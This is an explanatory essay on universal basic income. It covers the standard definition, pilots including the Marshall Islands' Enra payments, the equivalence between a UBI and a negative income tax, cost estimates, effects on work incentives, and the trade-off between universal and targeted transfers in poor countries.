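# Universal basic income as a way to share wealth: design, universality, and whether a payment is a handout or an entitlement

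## What is a universal basic income?

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment that a government makes to every member of a society, whatever they earn and whether or not they work. A surgeon and an unemployed cleaner receive the same amount, and neither has to report an income or show that they are looking for a job to get it. The surgeon may well pay the money back in taxes. As of late 2026, one country, the Marshall Islands in the Pacific, makes such a payment nationwide.

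The usual definition of a universal basic income comes from the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an association of researchers and campaigners founded in 1986. BIEN's *About basic income* lists five features: the payment is made in cash, at regular intervals, to individuals rather than households, to everyone, and without a means test or work requirement. Socialists, feminists and free-market economists have all argued for some form of the idea, so the name covers many incompatible plans.

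BIEN settled that wording at a congress in Seoul in 2016, after a long argument about what to leave out. According to Prochazka's *How basic income became impossible to ignore* (2026), some of the thirty or so people in the drafting workshop wanted the definition to include a minimum amount, so that no government could hand out a token sum and call it a basic income. Others worried that a minimum would disqualify small schemes that might later grow. The final definition has no minimum, but a majority expressed its hope for a decent amount in a separate resolution. A payment can therefore meet BIEN's definition and still be far too small to live on.

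### What changes when a feature goes missing

Cash is probably the least disputed of the five features. It lets people choose what to consume, whereas a government that gives out food, housing or vouchers makes that choice for them.

Regular payments let people plan. Taiwan's government sent every resident NT$6,000 in 2023 and NT$10,000 in 2025, and in 2026 a group of lawmakers proposed another NT$10,000 at a cost of about NT$236 billion. These payments were universal, but each round needed a new political decision, so Prochazka (2026), in *Taiwan is considering more universal cash. It should be permanent*, argues for a permanent payment instead. The effect of regularity on people's wellbeing is less clear. Gomboc, Zagoranski and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Review on the Impact of Various Types of Universal Basic Income*, describe a Kenyan programme that paid some recipients monthly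 and others in a lump sum. Researchers found no difference in general mental health between the two groups. The monthly payments improved food security more, while the lump sums were associated with lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

Paying individuals rather than households matters most in marriages where only one partner earns. Among opposite-sex married couples in the United States, only the husband had a job in 18.5 percent and only the wife in 6.8 percent, according to 2019 figures in Stanford Basic Income Lab's *Visualizing Basic Income Research*. Most welfare offices assess the household, so a spouse without earnings often gets nothing in her own name. A UBI would give her money of her own and, if it were large enough, the means to leave. The Lab's most detailed evidence comes from a 2011–2012 trial in villages of Madhya Pradesh, India, where 85 percent of surveyed participants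 thought the payments had improved women's position in the household. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody in the trial received a household payment for comparison, mothers collected their children's grants as well as their own, and a women's union was active in half of the villages.

A government can also use a conditional cash transfer, which people keep receiving only if they do something in return, such as sending their children to school. In one trial that Gomboc and colleagues review, some schoolgirls received cash only if they attended more than 80 percent of the time, and others received it unconditionally. Psychological distress fell in both groups, but it fell further in the unconditional group. The researchers attributed the difference to worry about losing the money among the girls who had to meet the condition.

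The last feature is universality. A universal payment has no means test, which is a check of income or assets that decides who qualifies for a benefit. This distinguishes it from a targeted transfer, which goes to people whom officials judge to be in need. A scheme that drops universality but keeps the other four features is a guaranteed income. It pays cash, with no conditions on what recipients do, to people below an income limit or in some chosen group. The negative income tax is similar, with a payment that shrinks at a set rate as a person earns more.

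The word "unconditional" is used in different ways. BIEN uses it to mean, among other things, that there is no means test. Most researchers who run trials use it more narrowly, for money that comes without rules about work or spending, so they call a payment unconditional even if only poor people can get it. The narrow sense is more useful because it separates what people must do to get the money from who can get it.

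The table uses the narrow sense.

| Type of payment | Cash | Regular | To individuals | No rules on behaviour | To everyone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Marshall Islands, since November 2025 |
| Guaranteed income | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | No | $500 a month for low-income adults in Hudson, New York |
| Means-tested benefit | Often | Yes | Usually to households | Often not | No | Welfare payments to poor families |
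| Conditional cash transfer | Yes | Yes | Varies | No | Usually not | Cash for schoolgirls who attend class |
| One-off cheque | Yes | No | Usually | Yes | Sometimes | Taiwan, 2023 and 2025 |

Much of the dispute over means tests is about how they affect the people who have to pass them. Some eligible people never apply or give up halfway, which lowers take-up, the share of eligible people who receive a benefit. Others receive the money but suffer stigma, a loss of standing in other people's eyes or their own. Supporters of UBI contrast this with an entitlement, a payment that a person can claim as a right, without pleading need or depending on an official's discretion. The distinction isn't absolute, since the law can also give poor people a right to a means-tested benefit.

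### From Thomas Paine to the pilots

In 1797 Thomas Paine proposed a grant for every citizen on reaching adulthood, but it was a single lump sum, so it would not meet BIEN's definition. The Belgian socialist Joseph Charlier came closer in 1848 with a "territorial dividend" that would provide a regular income, and the economist James Meade wrote about a "social dividend" from the 1930s onwards. According to the Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income?*, all three proposals share the idea that people collectively, or earlier generations, produced part of a society's wealth, and that everyone should get a share of that part.

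The North American debate of the 1960s and 1970s had other roots. Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, argued for a negative income tax in 1962. He wanted to raise the lowest incomes without distorting prices, and to shrink the bureaucracy that decided which poor people deserved help. Martin Luther King Jr., the Black Panther Party and the National Welfare Rights Organization, a movement of welfare recipients, pressed for a guaranteed income on grounds of economic justice, at a time when discrimination kept many Black Americans out of work. Governments in the United States and Canada ran trials. In the Canadian trial, Mincome, married women worked fewer hours and used the money to take longer maternity leaves. These were mostly plans for topping up low incomes, and when BIEN formed in 1986, its founders ruled out means tests to distinguish basic income from them.

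American interest then lapsed for decades. It revived around 2016, when the technology incubator Y Combinator began a test in Oakland, California, and Switzerland held the first national referendum on the idea. The proposal lost, with 23.1 percent of voters, more than half a million people, in favour. The Stanford Lab attributes the American revival mainly to fear that automation would push workers out of jobs, and partly to growing inequality and insecure work. The fear of automation is partly about how national income is divided between the labour share, which workers receive as pay, and the capital share, which goes to owners of companies, land and machines. If machines take over more of the work, the capital share may grow while most people own little capital. A payment to everyone could be a way to share some of that income.

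In January 2017 Finland's government began a pilot that paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people, who kept the money if they found a job. The same year a charity in Kenya began paying about 75 cents a day to more than 20,000 people in some 200 villages. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs describes this pilot, which is due to end in 2029, as the largest and longest. *Basic Income and Human Needs Satisfaction* (Langridge, Hamilton and Dobill, 2025) reports that cities, charities and philanthropists in the United States have launched over 150 pilots since 2017, many of them with federal pandemic money.

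### What a pilot tests

Most of these pilots were not universal. HudsonUP, the project in Hudson, offered $500 a month for five years, $30,000 in all, but only adults who lived on less than the area's median income could apply, and a weighted lottery chose the recipients. The first group had 25 people. Langridge and colleagues, who interviewed 15 of them, call the project an unconditional basic income experiment but say the payments were not universal. In Finland, every participant came from the unemployment rolls. Gomboc and colleagues found 13 studies from low- and middle-income countries that met their criteria, and all 13 covered programmes for particular economic groups.

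A trial of this sort can show what a few hundred dollars a month does for people who are short of money, but not whether they feel less stigmatised when their better-off neighbours get the same payment, because those neighbours get nothing. It may even create a new division between people who are selected and people who aren't. Sini Marttinen, one of the Finnish participants, likened selection to "winning the lottery", which is very different from having a right as a member of a society. Nobody in the trial pays tax to fund the payments either, since the money comes from outside. The World Bank (2019) similarly pointed out that pilots cannot fully answer questions about financing, inflation, pensions or politics, because those arise across a whole system.

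Saturation sites, where organisers offer the payment to all residents, come closer to a universal basic income. The village trials in India and Kenya used this design, and they can detect effects on neighbours and local prices. But an outside body funded the payments for a limited time. Villagers who receive a charity's gift together may feel very differently about it from citizens who hold a claim on their own state, and no village trial can settle whether they do.

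### One national scheme

Until recently, no country had a permanent national UBI. In 2019 the World Bank could identify only two countries that had ever had a national scheme, Mongolia and Iran, and both schemes were short-lived. Iran's began in 2011 to make up for the end of subsidies on bread, fuel and electricity, and it supplied 29 percent of the average household's income. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend, but only at the state level. As late as October 2025, the IMF's *Republic of the Marshall Islands 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) stated that no country was running a full-scale, permanent UBI.

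The following month the Marshall Islands made its first payment under a scheme locally called Enra, after a woven food basket. Every resident citizen, including children, can receive about $200 a quarter, with no means test or work requirement. The IMF put the yearly $800 at roughly 6 percent of the average formal-sector wage, so this basic income is too small to live on. The money comes from a trust fund that the United States has largely financed under a treaty with the islands.

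In the first year of the Marshall Islands program, 33,119 people took part in the first round of payments and 40,610 in the second (Johnson, 2026), so take-up was not automatic even without a means test. Because the fund released a fixed sum each quarter, the increase in recipients reduced each payment to about $160 until a World Bank grant restored it. Officials also had to decide who was eligible. They began checking travel records and removed about 410 people who had been abroad for more than 90 days, with exceptions for students, diplomats and medical patients. *Enra payment distributed* (2026), in the Marshall Islands Journal, reports that 40,714 people received $215.85 each in August 2026.

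Enra has all five features, at least for resident citizens, but foreigners who live on the islands get nothing. It is weakest on permanence, because a joint committee of Marshallese and American members approves the money one year at a time, and the American members hold an effective veto. The committee has approved $32 million in payments for the 2027 fiscal year, or just under $200 a quarter for each of August's recipients, according to the Trust Fund for the People of the Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Trust Fund Committee Approves Fiscal Year 2027 Individual Support Distribution* (2026). The IMF wants the government to replace the scheme with a more targeted one as soon as it can. There is not much evidence yet about what the payments do. Nematova and Ryu, in *Beyond Cash*, written for the UN's development agency, point out that counts of people and dollars are weak evidence of what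 happens once the money arrives.

### The case for paying everyone

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, sees Enra as an attempt to turn outside money into "a shared dividend rather than discretionary aid". That phrase captures much of the case for universality, which rests on two claims. The first is that paying everyone builds social membership and agency. Social membership means that people treat one another, and see themselves, as equal members of a society. Agency is the ability to set one's own goals and act on them, including the power to refuse a bad job or leave a bad marriage. The second claim is that aid for the poor alone stigmatises the people who take it.

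With suitable taxes, a universal scheme and a means-tested one can leave every person in the country with the same net income. If paying everyone still makes a difference, the difference must come from how the money reaches people, how far they can rely on it, what they take it to mean, or how voters respond to it.

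## How does a universal payment redistribute income?

Paying a surgeon and a cleaner the same amount does not change the gap between their incomes in money terms. The tax that funds the payment narrows that gap, so whom a UBI helps depends on the payment and the tax together.

In the simplest version, the government funds the payment by taxing all income at a flat rate t and dividing the revenue equally. Each person receives a payment b, which equals t times the mean income. Someone who earns y pays ty in tax and has a disposable income of b + (1 − t)y. Their net transfer, the payment minus the tax, is b − ty, or t × (mean income − y). People who earn less than the mean therefore gain, people who earn more lose, and people who earn exactly the mean break even.

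Suppose five people have incomes of 0, 20, 40, 60 and 130 thousand. Their mean income is 50 thousand, so a 25 percent income tax funds a payment of 12.5 thousand to each person.

| Income | Tax at 25% | Payment | Net transfer | Disposable income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5 | +12.5 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 12.5 | +7.5 | 27.5 |
| 40 | 10 | 12.5 | +2.5 | 42.5 |
| 60 | 15 | 12.5 | −2.5 | 57.5 |
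| 130 | 32.5 | 12.5 | −20 | 110 |
| Total: 250 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 0 | 250 |

Three of the five gain, because the one high income pulls the mean above the median. Real incomes are skewed in the same way. In the American figures in Chang, Han and Kim (2024), *Negative income tax and universal basic income in the eyes of Aiyagari*, the median is $61,937 and the mean is $87,864, so a flat-tax UBI would leave the median household better off.

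Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. It equals the average gap between the incomes of two people drawn at random, divided by twice the mean income. Among the five people, the average gap is 48 and twice the mean is 100, so the Gini is 0.48. The tax and payment together shrink every gap by a quarter and leave the mean unchanged, so the Gini falls to 0.36. In general, the new Gini is (1 − t) times the old one if the scheme does not change how people work or save.

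### The same incomes from a means test

Now suppose the government replaces the universal payment with a negative income tax. It pays the full 12.5 only to people with no income and withdraws the payment as they earn. The phase-out rate is 25 percent, meaning that the payment falls by 0.25 for each extra unit earned. The payment runs out at an income of 50, and the government taxes income above 50 at 25 percent. The person on 20 loses 5 of the payment and keeps 7.5. The person on 60 pays a quarter of the 10 above the threshold, which is 2.5, and the person on 130 pays a quarter of 80, which is 20. All five have the same net transfers as in the table.

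In *How to Increase Taxes on the Rich (If You Must)* (2019), the economist Gregory Mankiw describes asking a group of Harvard undergraduates to choose between two plans. Plan A paid $1,000 a month to people with no income, withdrew 20 cents for every dollar earned, and taxed income above $60,000 at 20 percent. Plan B paid $1,000 a month to everyone and taxed all income at 20 percent. Under either plan, someone with no income gets $12,000 a year, someone earning $60,000 gets nothing on balance, and someone earning $160,000 pays $20,000. Yet over 90 percent of the students preferred A, mostly because they saw no reason to send money to Bill Gates. Chang and colleagues proved the general result that a negative income tax has the same net effect on every household as a flat-tax UBI, as long as the guarantee is the same and the phase-out rate equals the tax rate. Milton Friedman wrote that a basic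 income "is simply another way to introduce a negative income tax", in a passage reprinted in the World Economic Forum's *The cost of universal basic income might be lower than you think* (2017).

This answers the students' objection. Gates would receive $12,000 and pay far more than that in extra tax, so the universal plan leaves him no better off than the means-tested one. The labels "universal" and "targeted" are therefore a poor guide to who ends up with the money. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle, who has worked on UBI proposals for Britain, points out that a government can turn any means-tested benefit into a universal one by changing the tax code. To give £100 a week to the poorest tenth, it could pay everybody £100 a week and collect an extra £100 a week in tax from each person in the other nine tenths.

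The rebuilt version has the same faults as the original, though. In Nettle's example, someone who earns a pound too much to count among the poorest tenth would lose £100 a week, however the government did the accounting. The equivalence also holds only between carefully matched schemes. A flat-tax UBI, for example, is not equivalent to an ordinary welfare benefit that disappears after a few thousand dollars of earnings.

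### Where the equivalence fails

Even matched schemes can differ in practice. Suppose the person on 60 loses their job at the end of June, having earned 30. Under both schemes, they are due a net 5 for the year. Under the UBI, their tax stops with their wages but the payment continues, so they receive 6.25 between July and December. Under a negative income tax that settles up once a year, they may wait until the following spring for payment. A faster system would require them to apply and an official to check the application. Nettle calls the UBI "present by default" and the negative income tax "absent by default", and thinks this is the distinction that matters.

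Applications also lead to mistakes because some people never apply and officials misjudge others. A UBI can also miss people, as happened in the Marshall Islands, but it doesn't require income estimates before payment.

A UBI and a negative income tax can also differ in how they treat couples. If the people on 0 and 130 are married, they lose 7.5 between them under the UBI, but the partner without earnings receives 12.5 in their own name. A negative income tax that assesses couples jointly, with a doubled threshold of 100, also costs them 7.5 but sends the partner without earnings nothing. If the government sets the couple's threshold at 80, on the grounds that two people can share a home, they lose 12.5.

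Taxing a universal payment back from people who need it less is hardest in countries where the government doesn't know what most people earn. Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, cite estimates that 87.5 percent of employed people in Indonesia and 79 percent in Peru have incomes below the threshold for income tax. A negative income tax is hardly possible there, because officials have no earnings records to phase it out with. A UBI is possible, but income tax cannot recover any of it from the untaxed majority. Someone at the 5th percentile and someone at the 70th would get the same net transfer, and the few people who pay income tax would have to pay for both.

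Some critics accept the equivalence on paper but still object to moving so much money around. The Niskanen Center's *Universal Basic Income Is Just a Negative Income Tax* uses the economist Arthur Okun's comparison of redistribution to carrying water in a leaky bucket. On this view, if the state taxes the wealthy and hands the money straight back, some of it is lost for no purpose. But the loss that worries economists most comes from high tax rates discouraging work and saving, and those rates are identical in matched schemes. That leaves administration and tax evasion, and Mankiw thinks the universal plan would be simpler to administer. The campaigner Scott Santens has argued that people also react differently to losing a benefit and to paying a tax. That may well be true, but it is a psychological claim that can't be tested by arithmetic.

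### Gross cost and net cost

In September 2026 President Trump promised every American adult a one-off $5,000 if Republicans kept control of Congress. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, told Fortune (2026) that this would cost about $1.35 trillion. At that rate, paying each adult $1,000 a month would cost 2.4 times as much, or about $3.24 trillion a year. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *$5,000 Dividends Would Cost $1.2 Trillion* counts only adult citizens, which would bring the cost of the monthly payment to roughly $2.9 trillion a year. The Cato Institute's *Debatable* puts the cost of $1,000 a month for every American at $3.7 trillion, half of the federal budget.

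These are gross costs, the sum of all the payments. Among the five people, the gross cost is 62.5, but 40 of that comes back as tax from the same people who received it. The remaining 22.5 is the net cost, the amount transferred from the people who lose to the people who gain.

Estimates of a UBI's net cost are much lower than its gross cost. Harvey, in *The Relative Cost of a Universal Basic Income*, used 2002 American incomes to compare a UBI with an equivalent negative income tax, each large enough to end official poverty. The UBI required $1.69 trillion in additional government spending and the negative income tax $826 billion. The gap was wider in the economy that Chang and colleagues simulated, where the UBI cost 15.4 percent of GDP and the negative income tax 3.8 percent. Their simulated incomes are much more equal than real American incomes, which probably makes the lower figure too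 low. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who supports basic income, estimated a net cost of $539 billion in *The Cost of Basic Income*, about a sixth of the gross cost of $3.415 trillion. In his calculation, the typical family that gained had about two people, earned about $27,000, and ended up nearly $9,000 better off. Rossbach and Widerquist (2026), in *The Falling Cost of Basic Income in the United States*, repeated the calculation with 2024 data for a UBI of $16,000 per adult and $8,000 per child, and found that the net cost as a share of GDP has been falling for more than fifty years.

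A net cost means little without the tax rate it assumes. Rossbach and Widerquist assume a marginal rate of 50 percent, so a single adult stops gaining at $32,000. Raising the rate always lowers the net cost, because fewer people come out ahead. If the government in the five-person example kept the payment at 12.5 but took back half of each person's earnings until the payment was gone, the person on 20 would gain only 2.5, and the net cost would drop from 22.5 to 15 at the expense of low earners.

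The gross cost still matters, because a legislature has to pass the tax that covers it. Perhaps the clearest way to state that cost is as a tax rate. A UBI worth 20 percent of mean income needs a 20 percent tax on every dollar of income, on top of existing taxes, and a higher rate if the tax makes people earn less. Subtracting the tax people pay from the payment they receive also works only if a tax funds the payment. Trump's promise came with no clear source of funding, so its gross cost would be added to the national debt. According to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, it would raise the deficit before interest from a projected $780 billion to $2 trillion.

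### How much, and instead of what?

Many economists who discuss UBI mean a payment that people could live on. Hoynes and Rothstein's *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries* (2019) takes as its standard case $12,000 a year for every adult. That would have brought a single adult under 65 almost up to the 2017 poverty line of $12,752 and a married couple somewhat above the line for couples, but left single parents below theirs. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate the gross cost at about $3 trillion, or three quarters of all 2017 federal spending.

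A smaller payment may be easier to justify than a large one. Chang and colleagues modeled UBIs funded by a flat tax and found that average welfare was highest with a payment of 7.2 percent of average income, funded by an 8 percent tax. A payment of 20 percent of average income left people slightly worse off on average than no scheme. It also lowered long-run output by 12 percent, because people in the model worked less and saved less against bad times. These figures don't show what a UBI would add to an existing welfare state, because the comparison was with an imaginary economy without taxes or benefits. A negative income tax that didn't have to match the UBI raised average welfare slightly more than the best UBI. It guaranteed about 19.5 percent of average income to people with nothing, reduced the payment by roughly a quarter of what they earned, and cost 2.3 percent of GDP.

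How a universal payment redistributes income depends as much on what it replaces as on its size. In the five-person example, nobody received benefits before the UBI. If the person with no income had been getting 15 in benefits, and the government abolished those benefits to pay for the UBI, that person would be 2.5 worse off.

Spreading current US transfers evenly across the population would shift large sums from old and disabled people to younger ones without children, and from poor households to middle-income ones. Transfers now go mainly to the old, the disabled and poor families with children. After adjusting for household size, Hoynes and Rothstein found that households with elderly members received about $12,600 per person, disabled households $8,000, families with children $2,200 and everyone else $500. The average household with someone over 65 received $17,400 in Social Security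 pensions and public health insurance worth $12,900. If a $12,000 UBI replaced both, the average older person's transfers would fall by more than a third.

Keeping pensions and public health insurance would avoid the problem but leave little else to cut. Abolishing all the other programmes would cover only about a fifth of the $3 trillion, so most of the money would have to come from new taxes. Charles Murray, a political scientist, claimed that a UBI replacing all these programmes could roughly pay for itself. Hoynes and Rothstein disagree. They attribute the difference partly to Murray's smaller payment, which he phases out at higher incomes, and partly to his longer list of programmes to abolish, which includes federal student loans and farm subsidies.

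Adding a UBI to existing benefits and funding it with a progressive tax would move a great deal of money to the poor. The Aspen Economic Strategy Group's *Universal Basic Income (UBI) as a Policy Response to Current Challenges* (2019) objects that the same revenue would do more for the poor if the government concentrated it on them. This objection applies if the government would raise the same limited revenue for either scheme, because it then has to choose between paying everyone and giving more to the poor. If it would raise more for a universal scheme, Mankiw's example seems to answer the objection, since the rich pay their money back in tax.

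Some schemes need hardly any new money. Nettle describes a British proposal for £63 a week, too little to live on, which the government would fund mainly by abolishing the personal allowance, the amount people can earn before paying income tax. The allowance is worth nothing to someone who earns too little to use it, so replacing it with cash moves money towards people on low incomes. In the modelling that Nettle cites, poverty falls by 23 percent among working-age adults and by 54 percent among children. Such models usually assume that people don't change their behaviour in response.

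### What to tax

If a flat tax funds the payment, a person breaks even when they have the average amount of whatever is taxed, such as income, spending or land. A progressive income tax raises the break-even point because the highest earners pay more of the cost.

Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, wanted to fund $1,000 a month for every adult citizen with a value-added tax. Firms pay this tax at each stage of production and pass it on in shop prices. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) quotes Yang's argument that the tax is "impossible to wriggle out of" because it sits in the supply chain. Mankiw likes it because a tax on consumption doesn't penalise saving, so an executive who invests a fortune pays less than one who spends it on Ferraris and private jets. But people living only on the UBI pay the tax too. If prices rise by 10 percent, $1,000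 buys about 9 percent less, and the government has to raise the payment to make up for it.

Another advantage of a consumption tax in poor countries is that it reaches people who file no tax return. Hanna and Olken note that it can recover part of a UBI from households below the income-tax threshold. But it takes roughly the same share of everyone's spending, so governments have little room to spare the poorest.

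Land is the oldest proposed tax base for a universal payment. Henry George, an American writer on economics, argued in 1879 for a tax on the value of land alone, and Paine had already based his case for a grant to every citizen on what landowners owe everyone else. In theory, a land tax should discourage neither work nor building, because nobody can avoid it by producing less land. Ownership of valuable land is also concentrated, so most people would pay less than the average in tax and gain overall. But assessors would have to value the ground separately from the buildings on it, and some owners, such as pensioners in expensive cities, have valuable land and little cash. Newer proposals would tax AI companies and other capital.

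### Effects on the incentive to work

A UBI can discourage work through the tax that funds it, even though nobody loses the payment by earning more. In the five-person example, everyone keeps 75 of each extra 100 they earn, where before they kept all of it.

A UBI changes the incentive to work in three ways:

- **The income effect.** People with more money can afford to work less, and some will. This happens even if the money falls from the sky.
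- **The tax rate.** A higher tax makes an extra hour of work worth less. Economists call the response a substitution effect.
- **The end of steep phase-outs.** If the UBI replaces a benefit that shrinks quickly as people earn, the people who were on that benefit gain more from working than before.

The third effect can be large for the people concerned. For most of its history, the main American welfare programme for single mothers, which ended in 1996, took away a dollar of benefit for every dollar earned above a small allowance. In the five-person example, a payment of 12.5 with a 100 percent phase-out would leave someone who earned 10 with the same income as someone who earned nothing. It would cost only 12.5 in total instead of 22.5, because the person on 20 would get nothing. A steep phase-out severely reduces the incentive to earn for a few poor people, whereas a UBI reduces it less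 but for nearly everybody.

Hoynes and Rothstein expect a universal payment to reduce work overall in the United States, at least in the short run. They doubt that the third effect would help many people, because tax credits for low-paid workers have replaced much of the old cash welfare since the 1990s, and combined phase-out rates are now moderate on average. From earlier research on how people respond to extra income, they calculate that $12,000 per adult would reduce hours worked by 1.6 to 3.3 percent, counting only the income effect. Chang and colleagues also included the tax and let saving fall over the long run, and in their model the 20 percent scheme cut hours by 10 percent. Trials have measured how people respond to receiving the money, but usually without the tax.

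Whether less work is a problem depends on what the scheme is for. A fall in paid work should worry someone who wants a UBI to get people off welfare and into jobs, but someone who wants it to support parents looking after children, or workers whose jobs have disappeared, may see that fall as one of its aims.

*Optimal Income Transfer Programs* (Saez, 2002) showed that if a government cares about both the poor and work, the right size for the guarantee depends on how people respond to incentives. They can change their hours or effort in a job they already have, or decide whether to work at all.

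Suppose people mostly decide whether to work at all. Saez's formula for the best tax on a low-paid job is then

(T₁ − T₀) / (c₁ − c₀) = (1 − g₁) / η₁

Here T₁ is the tax on someone in the job and T₀ the tax on someone without work, and a negative tax is a payment. The c's are what each has left to spend. g₁ is how much the government values an extra dollar for the low-paid worker relative to a dollar of public money, and η₁ is how strongly people respond to the gain from working. If g₁ is 1.2 and η₁ is 0.5, the right-hand side is −0.4, so the worker should get a bigger payment than the person without a job, because extra help for low-paid workers draws people into jobs and that saves the government money. Someone who earns $6,000 would receive $4,000 more from the government than someone who earns nothing, and would have $10,000 more to spend.

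If people mostly adjust their hours, the same help encourages slightly better-paid workers to work less until they qualify for it. The best policy is then a large guarantee that the government withdraws quickly. Hanna and Olken give much the same condition for a UBI in the tax schedule, which is that hours should respond more strongly to pay than decisions to enter or leave work do.

Saez simulated the trade-off with American earnings from 1996. If taxes and benefits had no effect on whether people worked, the best guarantee was $9,900 a year. With a moderate effect it was $7,300, and with a strong one it was $4,500, plus a small subsidy on the first $6,000 of earnings. Saez read the evidence of the time as showing that low earners respond mainly by entering or leaving work, which favours a smaller guarantee. Even the $9,900 version is very different from a UBI with a modest flat tax, because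 it withdraws the money at around 70 percent as earnings rise. The model also leaves out second earners in couples and treats each year separately. Over a lifetime, almost everybody works at some point, so the choice becomes how much to work, which favours a larger guarantee.

The result also depends on how much the government cares about the poorest. When Saez assumed a very strong preference for helping them, the best guarantee stayed above $11,000 even if financial incentives strongly affected whether people worked. Better data on those effects would therefore not be enough to settle the size of a basic income.

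## Does paying everyone help the poor less than targeting them?

Each person ends up with the same income under a flat-tax UBI as under a matching negative income tax, as long as the government can collect the extra tax that the UBI needs. Many governments can't. If they have a fixed sum to give away, every payment to someone better off leaves less for the poor. A government that shares $300 equally among 300 people gives each $1. If it pays only the 100 poorest, each gets $3.

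This argument for targeting depends on the government knowing who the 100 poorest people are. In most poor countries it doesn't, because the poor mostly work on small farms, in casual jobs or in unregistered businesses, and no official record shows what they earn. Officials who try to identify them will therefore make mistakes. The exclusion error is the share of intended recipients whom a scheme misses, and the inclusion error is the share of everyone else whom it pays. With a given method of finding the poor, a government can reduce one only by accepting more of the other. A scheme that pays nobody has an inclusion error of zero but misses all of the poor. A UBI reaches all of the poor, at least on paper, but has an inclusion error of 100 percent because it also pays everyone else.

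### Predicting who is poor

The usual way to find the poor is a proxy-means test, which estimates a household's living standard from things an official can see. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use one.

The government starts with a survey of what households own and how much they consume. Researchers usually ran the survey for another purpose, so people had little reason to lie. Statisticians use it to fit a formula that predicts consumption from visible assets, such as the number of rooms, the roof material, or whether there is a fridge. Officials then go door to door, sometimes to millions of homes, and record the same assets. The formula predicts each household's consumption, and those with predictions below a cut-off get the benefit. Most governments pay them all the same amount, partly because they know the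 predictions are imprecise.

Hanna and Olken tested how well a formula can identify poor households, using 2010–2011 surveys of 263,705 households in Indonesia and 46,305 in Peru. They fitted a formula to half of each sample, using the 82 indicators in Indonesia's official test and the 72 in Peru's, and compared its predictions with the consumption recorded for the other half. The formulas explained 53 to 66 percent of the variation in consumption but still misjudged many households. To reach 80 percent of the intended recipients, roughly the poorest third in Indonesia and the poorest 28 percent in Peru, the governments would have had to accept an inclusion error of between 22 and 31 percent.

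### The best scheme misses half of the poor

The next question was which cut-off would do the most good with the budget of an existing programme, $1.83 billion a year in Indonesia and $274 million in Peru. Hanna and Olken measured the good done with a standard welfare function:

U = Σ (yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1−ρ) / (1 − ρ)

Here yᵢ is what household i has per person before the transfer, and bᵢ is the benefit per person. ρ sets how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. They used ρ = 3, which makes an extra dollar worth eight times as much to someone who has half as much.

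The best schemes covered only about 19 percent of the population in Indonesia and about 18 percent in Peru. Their inclusion errors were small, at 7.4 and 6.4 percent, but they missed 58.2 percent of the intended poor in Indonesia and 52.4 percent in Peru. The results were similar with ρ set at 1 or 5.

A scheme that misses most of the poor can be better for them as a group than one that reaches them all. Suppose that 100 of the 300 people in the earlier example are poor. With the Indonesian error rates, the government pays about 42 of the poor and 15 of the others, and each of them gets $5.26 instead of the $1 they would get if everyone were paid. The poor receive $221 in total instead of $100, though 58 of them get nothing. Olken said in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Targeting poverty* (2018), "It's not that you're doing a better job reaching the people in need."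 The gain comes from giving much more to the people the formula does find.

About a quarter of the people on the list in this example aren't poor. Some papers, such as *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Indonesia, call that share the inclusion error. Others define the term differently, so the same scheme can have an inclusion error of 7 percent in one paper and 26 percent in another.

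A UBI would save the cost of finding the poor, but that cost is small. Indonesia spent about $42 million and Peru $10.8 million every three years to update their databases, and each spent about $1.1 million a year to run them. Together, these costs came to 0.8 percent of the transfer budget in Indonesia and 1.7 percent in Peru.

Real targeted programmes can be much worse than simulated ones. In 2008 the Indonesian programme had an inclusion error of roughly 34 percent, though it was still far narrower than a UBI. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2004 review in which a quarter of the poverty-targeted programmes in low-income countries gave more to richer households than to poorer ones. A UBI would easily do better than those programmes. But a real UBI would also miss people. Most poor countries have no complete list of their residents,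 and many people have neither a postal address nor a bank account, so some would still have to enrol.

### The size of the budget

The advantage of a narrow scheme depends heavily on the budget. Suppose each of the 100 poor people consumes 10 units and each of the other 200 consumes 20. The narrow scheme pays 42 of the poor and 15 of the others, as before. A wider one pays 80 of the poor and 62 of the others, which is the less accurate end of the range that Hanna and Olken found. The table shows the gains under three budgets, using their welfare function with ρ = 3 and setting the gain from a UBI at 100.

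| Budget per head, as a share of a poor person's consumption | UBI | Narrow scheme | Wider scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 174 | 146 |
| 10% | 100 | 115 | 129 |
| 30% | 100 | 72 | 107 |

With a tiny budget, nobody gets enough for extra money to lose much of its value, so the best policy is to send as much as possible to people who are almost certainly poor. As the budget grows, the 42 poor people covered by the narrow scheme get more than they need while the other 58 still get nothing, and a UBI overtakes it. The wider scheme stays slightly ahead of the UBI. The Indonesian programme paid about $100 a year to roughly a third of households, which would have been around $30 each if shared among all households, so it is probably closest to the small-budget case in the first row. The finding that a government should miss more than half of the poor therefore applies to small budgets.

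The budget may also depend on the design, since voters might pay for a larger programme if they benefit from it too. Hanna and Olken acknowledge this but hold the budget fixed.

A government could also start from a goal and ask what it costs. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2025), Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues did this for cutting extreme poverty to 1 percent of the population in each country. They counted people as extremely poor if they lived on less than $2.15 a day, adjusted for local prices. The 2026 update covers 34 countries with 76 percent of the world's extreme poor. A UBI of $2.15 a day would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Payments based on each household's predicted need would reach the goal for $211 billion, or 19 percent as much. That is still four times the cost if governments knew exactly what every household consumed.

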